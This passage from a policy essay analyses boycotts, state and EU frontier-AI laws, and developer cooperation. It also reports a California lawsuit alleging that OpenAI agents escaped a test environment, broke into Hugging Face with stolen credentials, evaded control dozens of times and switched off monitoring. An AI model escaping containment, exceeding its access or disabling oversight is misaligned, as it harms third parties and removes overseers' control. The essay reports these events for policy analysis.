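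Lost sales don't seem to be the main reason companies concede to boycotts. King used share prices to estimate the commercial damage and newspaper articles to measure publicity. Share prices fell by an average of about 0.5% when a boycott began. Companies with larger falls were more likely to concede, but that relationship almost disappeared once King accounted for press coverage. Coverage predicted concessions better, and it also brought further falls in the share price. King's earlier paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), reached a similar conclusion and found that companies were especially likely to concede if their reputation or sales had already been declining.

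OpenAI fits much of this description. King found that large companies attract more coverage, as do boycotts with street protests and celebrity supporters. QuitGPT held a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters, and the actor Mark Ruffalo backed it. Informal groups usually get far less attention than established organisations, but the Pentagon dispute was already on front pages, so the campaign didn't have to draw the press to the issue. ChatGPT was also losing market share in the United States before the boycott took off.

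However, a study by Danye Wang of the University of Iowa found that consumer pressure rarely worked. It covered card payments and store visits at more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020. Shoppers' habits were hard to change, and investors, suppliers and regulators may have more power over a company, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. King has also become more doubtful about boycotts. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that there are now so many that a company might do better to "wait it out".

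These studies can explain why a company would concede quickly after losing few customers. But most companies in King's sample could concede without anyone else's agreement. Toyota, for example, withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's organisation considered racist. OpenAI needed the Pentagon's agreement to change its contract, and ChatGPT's users couldn't boycott the Pentagon because it doesn't sell them anything.

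### Did the reaction change the contract?

The order of events helps to show what could have prompted the amendment:

| Date | Reaction | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 27 February | More than 200 staff of Google and OpenAI have signed the open letter | Announces the deal at night |
| Saturday 28 February | Uninstalls rise 295% and Claude reaches first place in the App Store | Publishes some of the terms, and Altman concedes the deal was rushed |
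| Sunday 1 March | Downloads fall further | Answers critics, over the weekend, about data the government can buy |
| Monday 2 March | Claude passes ChatGPT in US downloads | Altman announces the added wording |
| Tuesday 3 March | Demonstrators gather outside OpenAI's headquarters | Altman is due to address all staff |
| By 10 March | The letter has nearly 900 signatures and Kalinowski has left | |

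The demonstration came too late to have caused the change. But the staff letter had hundreds of signatures before Monday, and the campaign was already claiming 1.5 million participants that day. Either could have influenced OpenAI, as could the criticism over the first weekend. OpenAI could also see its own cancellations as they happened, without relying on Sensor Tower's data.

The new wording most closely matched what critics of the contract had been saying about purchased data. It did not change the weapons clause, although the staff letter and QuitGPT both objected to autonomous weapons, and it did not address political donations. If OpenAI mainly wanted to end the boycott, it chose a concession that met only part of one demand, and the boycott continued.

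Altman's regret about how the deal looked fits King's finding that companies respond to damage to their reputation. It doesn't show whose opinion worried him, and he had reason to care about his employees at least as much as about users who paid $20 a month. He may also have wanted to stop Anthropic from presenting itself as the only company with real limits.

Public criticism probably brought about the amendment. OpenAI defended the original terms on Saturday but was changing them by Monday, and it had no other obvious reason to reopen a contract it had just agreed to. Outsiders can't tell how much the boycott added to the criticism from lawyers, journalists and staff. OpenAI's messages from that weekend might answer that question, but they aren't public.

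Google's deal is a rough comparison. Its reported terms were looser than OpenAI's in some respects, and about a thousand employees objected. But Google faced no consumer campaign as large, and it is not known to have changed anything. That suggests public attention matters more than the number of staff signatures, although Google also benefited from signing after others. QuitGPT had recommended Gemini in March as an alternative to ChatGPT. In May, the month after Google's deal became public, Gemini's daily users in the United States were still increasing.

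## Laws that back up or replace voluntary commitments

Customers and staff usually put pressure on one company at a time, and a company that gives in may fall behind rivals that don't face the same pressure. A law can bind all of them at once. Suppose one developer is eight weeks ahead of another, and each is deciding whether to spend six weeks testing whether its next model could help someone develop biological weapons. If only the leader runs the test, its lead shrinks to two weeks. If a law requires both to run it, a leader that wanted to test anyway keeps its eight-week lead.

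A law can keep a company that runs a safety test from losing ground to a rival that skips it, but only if the law requires the same test of both. A law that only makes each company keep its own promises helps less, because a rival that promised less has to do less. The law also has to cover the company's main rivals, and the penalty for breaking it has to outweigh the benefit of a six-week head start from skipping the test.

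### Who has to do what

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier developers. The EU's AI Act comes with a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
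| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the code usually calls for outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

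In SB 53, the California Legislature justified the law on the grounds that not all major developers reported enough to protect the public, even though publishing a safety framework had become normal among them. The law now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. With each new frontier model, they must also release a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

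SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, but the developer chooses the threshold. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. An earlier draft prescribed no particular standards for safety plans, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final version takes the same approach.

Legislators also softened the bill before passing it. According to a later California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the law, alleges that OpenAI asked the governor to exempt companies that work with the federal government on AI evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation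 advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI says it only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards.

New York also weakened its law. An amendment lowered the penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, to levels similar to California's and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier amendment had already removed the requirement for third-party auditors. But New York also gave its financial regulator the power to write further rules, including extra reporting duties, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. That could make New York's law the easiest of the three state laws to tighten, since the regulator wouldn't have to wait for the legislature.

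The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, including with its own framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The act is much more demanding than the White House accord of September 2026, because the state's attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit.

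The EU law comes closest to setting a common minimum standard. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, regardless of what they have promised in their own policies. Felstead credits provisions like this one with raising minimum safety standards in a coordinated way. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But the duties are broadly worded, so their effect depends heavily on how strictly the Commission interprets them.

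### Weakening a framework legally

A company can still weaken its framework under all of these laws, and none of the three states has to approve the change. California requires the company to publish the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days. Illinois copied that rule, and New York, which rewrote its law to match California's, appears to have the same one.

The state laws require that the justification not be misleading, but they set no standard for how good it must be. A developer could probably meet the requirement by stating, truthfully, that a rival has released a similar model without the safeguard. The competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are therefore compatible with these laws.

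If a company that signed the EU code changes its framework, it must record how and why and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. More importantly, Article 55 of the AI Act still requires the company to evaluate the model, even if it removes a test from its framework.

### Dropping a promised test

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $600 million a year. In its framework, it promises to run a six-week laboratory trial before any major release, to test whether the new model helps people make a pathogen. A competitor launches a strong product, and the developer decides to release its own model on 2 March without the trial.

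If the company says nothing and leaves its framework unchanged, it has broken California's law by failing to comply with that framework. If its release report implies that the trial took place, that is probably a second violation. The maximum fine for both is $2 million. The company earns about $69 million in six weeks, so an early release that raised revenue by only 5% over that period would bring in about $3.5 million. The fine might not deter the company, although the publicity might. OpenAI earns about $50 billion a year, or $1 million every ten or eleven minutes.

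On a literal reading of the 30-day rule, the developer could also do this legally by removing the promise from its framework on 1 March, releasing the model the next day, and publishing the new framework with its reasons by 31 March. The public might then learn of the change four weeks after the release. An attorney general could object that an unpublished version can't yet be the framework the company has to follow, and no court appears to have settled the question. The release report is still due by 2 March, and a careful reader might notice that it doesn't mention a trial.

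From 2028, an Illinois auditor would have to report the silent breach as a deviation. If the company had changed its framework first, the auditor could find that it had complied. In the EU, the company would have to show that it had properly evaluated the model another way. If it couldn't, it would risk a fine of around $18 million, several times what it gained.

The state laws therefore make it riskier for a company to break a promise quietly, but still allow it to withdraw the promise openly. They also give companies a reason to promise less. A competitor whose framework never mentioned a laboratory trial could release the same model on the same day without breaking any state law. Many frameworks were already too vague for outsiders to check, and a lawyer trying to avoid penalties would be unlikely to advise making them more specific.

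But the rules do produce a dated record of each retreat and the company's explanation for it, which voluntary policies didn't guarantee. They also protect employees who manage catastrophic risk if they report a violation to the authorities. In the example, the scientist preparing the trial could tell the attorney general that the company had cancelled it, and the company couldn't legally punish her.

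### The first disputes

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported on 10 February that a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and that OpenAI disputed this. Watchdog groups can't bring cases under the law.

The most important case so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI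 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. The complaint cites an intrusion into Australian government websites in June and OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had switched off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

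Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he proves this allegation, it would be some of the best evidence that rushing for commercial reasons weakened a developer's precautions. No court has yet ruled on any part of the case.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one. It also denies stonewalling Bonta's office (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The complaint about being singled out has some merit when developers are competing, because a court order that slowed OpenAI's testing would not bind Anthropic or Google, whereas a statute would. Still,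 other developers might tighten their own testing to avoid being sued next.

News reports of the suit don't mention a claim under SB 53, possibly because of how that law is worded. The known harm from the Hugging Face attack fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and consumer protection law has no such threshold. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count as a reportable incident, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each of those points.

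The penalties in the suit are small unless the court counts many violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once against the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order safer testing, either of which could cost much more.

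Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to hand over documents. A settlement before trial could prevent that. Such an account is needed because, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

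The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

California sued OpenAI even though the state had financial reasons not to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This dependence on the industry may have helped soften SB 53.

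### The gap around military contracts

None of these laws would have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Illinois and New York share California's exemption for lawful federal activity, so if the military used a model to plan a lawful strike that killed 60 people, the deaths wouldn't count as a catastrophe in any of the three states. Mass surveillance falls outside the laws' definitions of catastrophic risk even when a private company does it, because watching people doesn't in itself injure them or damage property.

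| Law | Can it limit what the Pentagon does with a model? | What happens if a federal contract conflicts with it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | No, if the use is lawful | The law gives way to the extent of a strict conflict |
| New York RAISE Act | No, if the use is lawful | The section on exceptions names only academic research and a public research consortium |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, if the use is lawful | The main sections contain no exception for federal contracts |
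| EU AI Act | No, it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Not relevant to US contracts |

These laws still apply to developers that sell to the military. OpenAI, for example, still has to publish a framework and report incidents involving its commercial models. But California's contract clause could affect the safeguards on a military version. Suppose a developer's framework promises a filter against biological weapons on every copy of its model, and a Pentagon contract requires a copy without one. The developer can't comply with both, so the state couldn't penalise it for breaking its framework. If the contract allowed all lawful uses but let the developer decide on the filters, there would be no strict conflict, and SB 53 would still apply.

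In Illinois and New York, the company might face a conflict that the statute doesn't resolve. The company would probably argue that a state can't obstruct a federal military contract, and a court might well agree.

### What Congress could change

Federal law could close this gap, because Congress can restrict the Pentagon as well as AI developers. If Congress banned the Pentagon from analysing purchased data about Americans in bulk, an "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover that work. Developers could then refuse to do it without losing contracts to competitors that agreed. Congress could do the same for autonomous weapons by requiring a person to approve each target.

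Such limits would have drawbacks. A ban on analysing bulk data could block a search for foreign spies, as could Anthropic's proposed wording, and a rule requiring approval of each target might be unworkable against incoming missiles. Legislators could write exceptions for these cases more easily than a supplier could, since a company knows little about military operations.

Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI in spring 2026, around the time of Google's deal with the Pentagon. The annual defense bill, an obvious place for limits on AI's use in surveillance and weapons, was still before Congress in early December, and no new limit on either use appears to have become law by then.

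Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has proposed amending the Defense Production Act to deal with retaliation against suppliers. Hegseth threatened to use that Act against Anthropic, but the designation still in force against the company depends on a separate procurement law. Protection from retaliation would therefore help a supplier in Anthropic's position only if it also covered actions taken under that law. It would also have to leave the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere and to keep a restricted model out of its contractors' weapons, though the second freedom is harder to define.

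Other proposals address safety in general. Some members of Congress want developers to submit the most powerful models for independent security audits, according to Reuters. In September, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

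A federal law could also lower the minimum. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's only if the federal standard includes equivalent audits, but this condition would have little effect if Congress overrode all state laws.

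### Agreements between developers

Without a law, developers could try to bind each other. After the summer's incidents, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown among US companies, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed on social media. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these developers, objected, saying that if the experiments were unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and that developers are liable for the damage their models do.

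OpenAI's charter contains an older conditional promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI would decide whether a rival met that description, which leaves it plenty of room to keep competing.

Felstead suggests milder ways for developers to cooperate, such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses to each other, exchanging safety methods, sharing computing power for safety work, and agreeing on technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran their safety tests on each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information, though few details are public.

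The legal risk comes from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A joint pause is riskier because it keeps products off the market, while sharing a method for detecting deceptive models restricts very little. Sharing information can also be risky if it reveals prices or release dates, which companies could use to compete less.

Companies also have little official guidance on working together. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. Felstead suggests new guidance or legislation modelled on existing protections for information sharing and joint research.

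It is hard to tell how much antitrust law deters developers from agreeing to slow down. No court appears to have ruled on an agreement to pause AI development, and a company that doesn't want to slow down could use the legal risk as an excuse. But a broad exemption might let a few large companies agree to release products more slowly and charge more for them while describing this as safety.

A statute avoids much of the antitrust risk of a voluntary agreement to slow down, because companies that obey the same rule aren't making an agreement with each other. US law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such a rule, so developers that want a slowdown have a fairly safe way to pursue one.

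### Objections to a legal minimum

Complying with state AI safety laws takes money and staff time. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes these laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard. The second description fits the main duties better, because the states share most of their definitions and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. Illinois's audits are the largest addition. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can probably afford the expense. The loss of safety researchers' time may matter more, if they end up preparing documents for auditors instead of testing models.

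Laws might also make weak practice permanent. Under SB 53, developers must explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which is little help if the consensus is poor. The law's computing threshold could also miss a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations. The state laws let each company decide what its framework contains, so companies remain free to do better. The greater danger is that legislators will consider the matter settled once every company has published a framework.

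The strength of the objection about foreign rivals depends on what the law requires. A Chinese developer that sells in Illinois or the EU has to follow the same rules there as an American one. But a developer that stays out of those markets isn't bound, and one that gives its model away may never reach $500 million in revenue. These gaps matter little when the law requires developers to publish a framework and report accidents, since neither slows a company down much. They matter much more for a law like the 60-to-90-day wait between models that Amodei wants. American companies would keep their places relative to each other, but all of them would lose up to three months to any foreign competitor that didn't wait.
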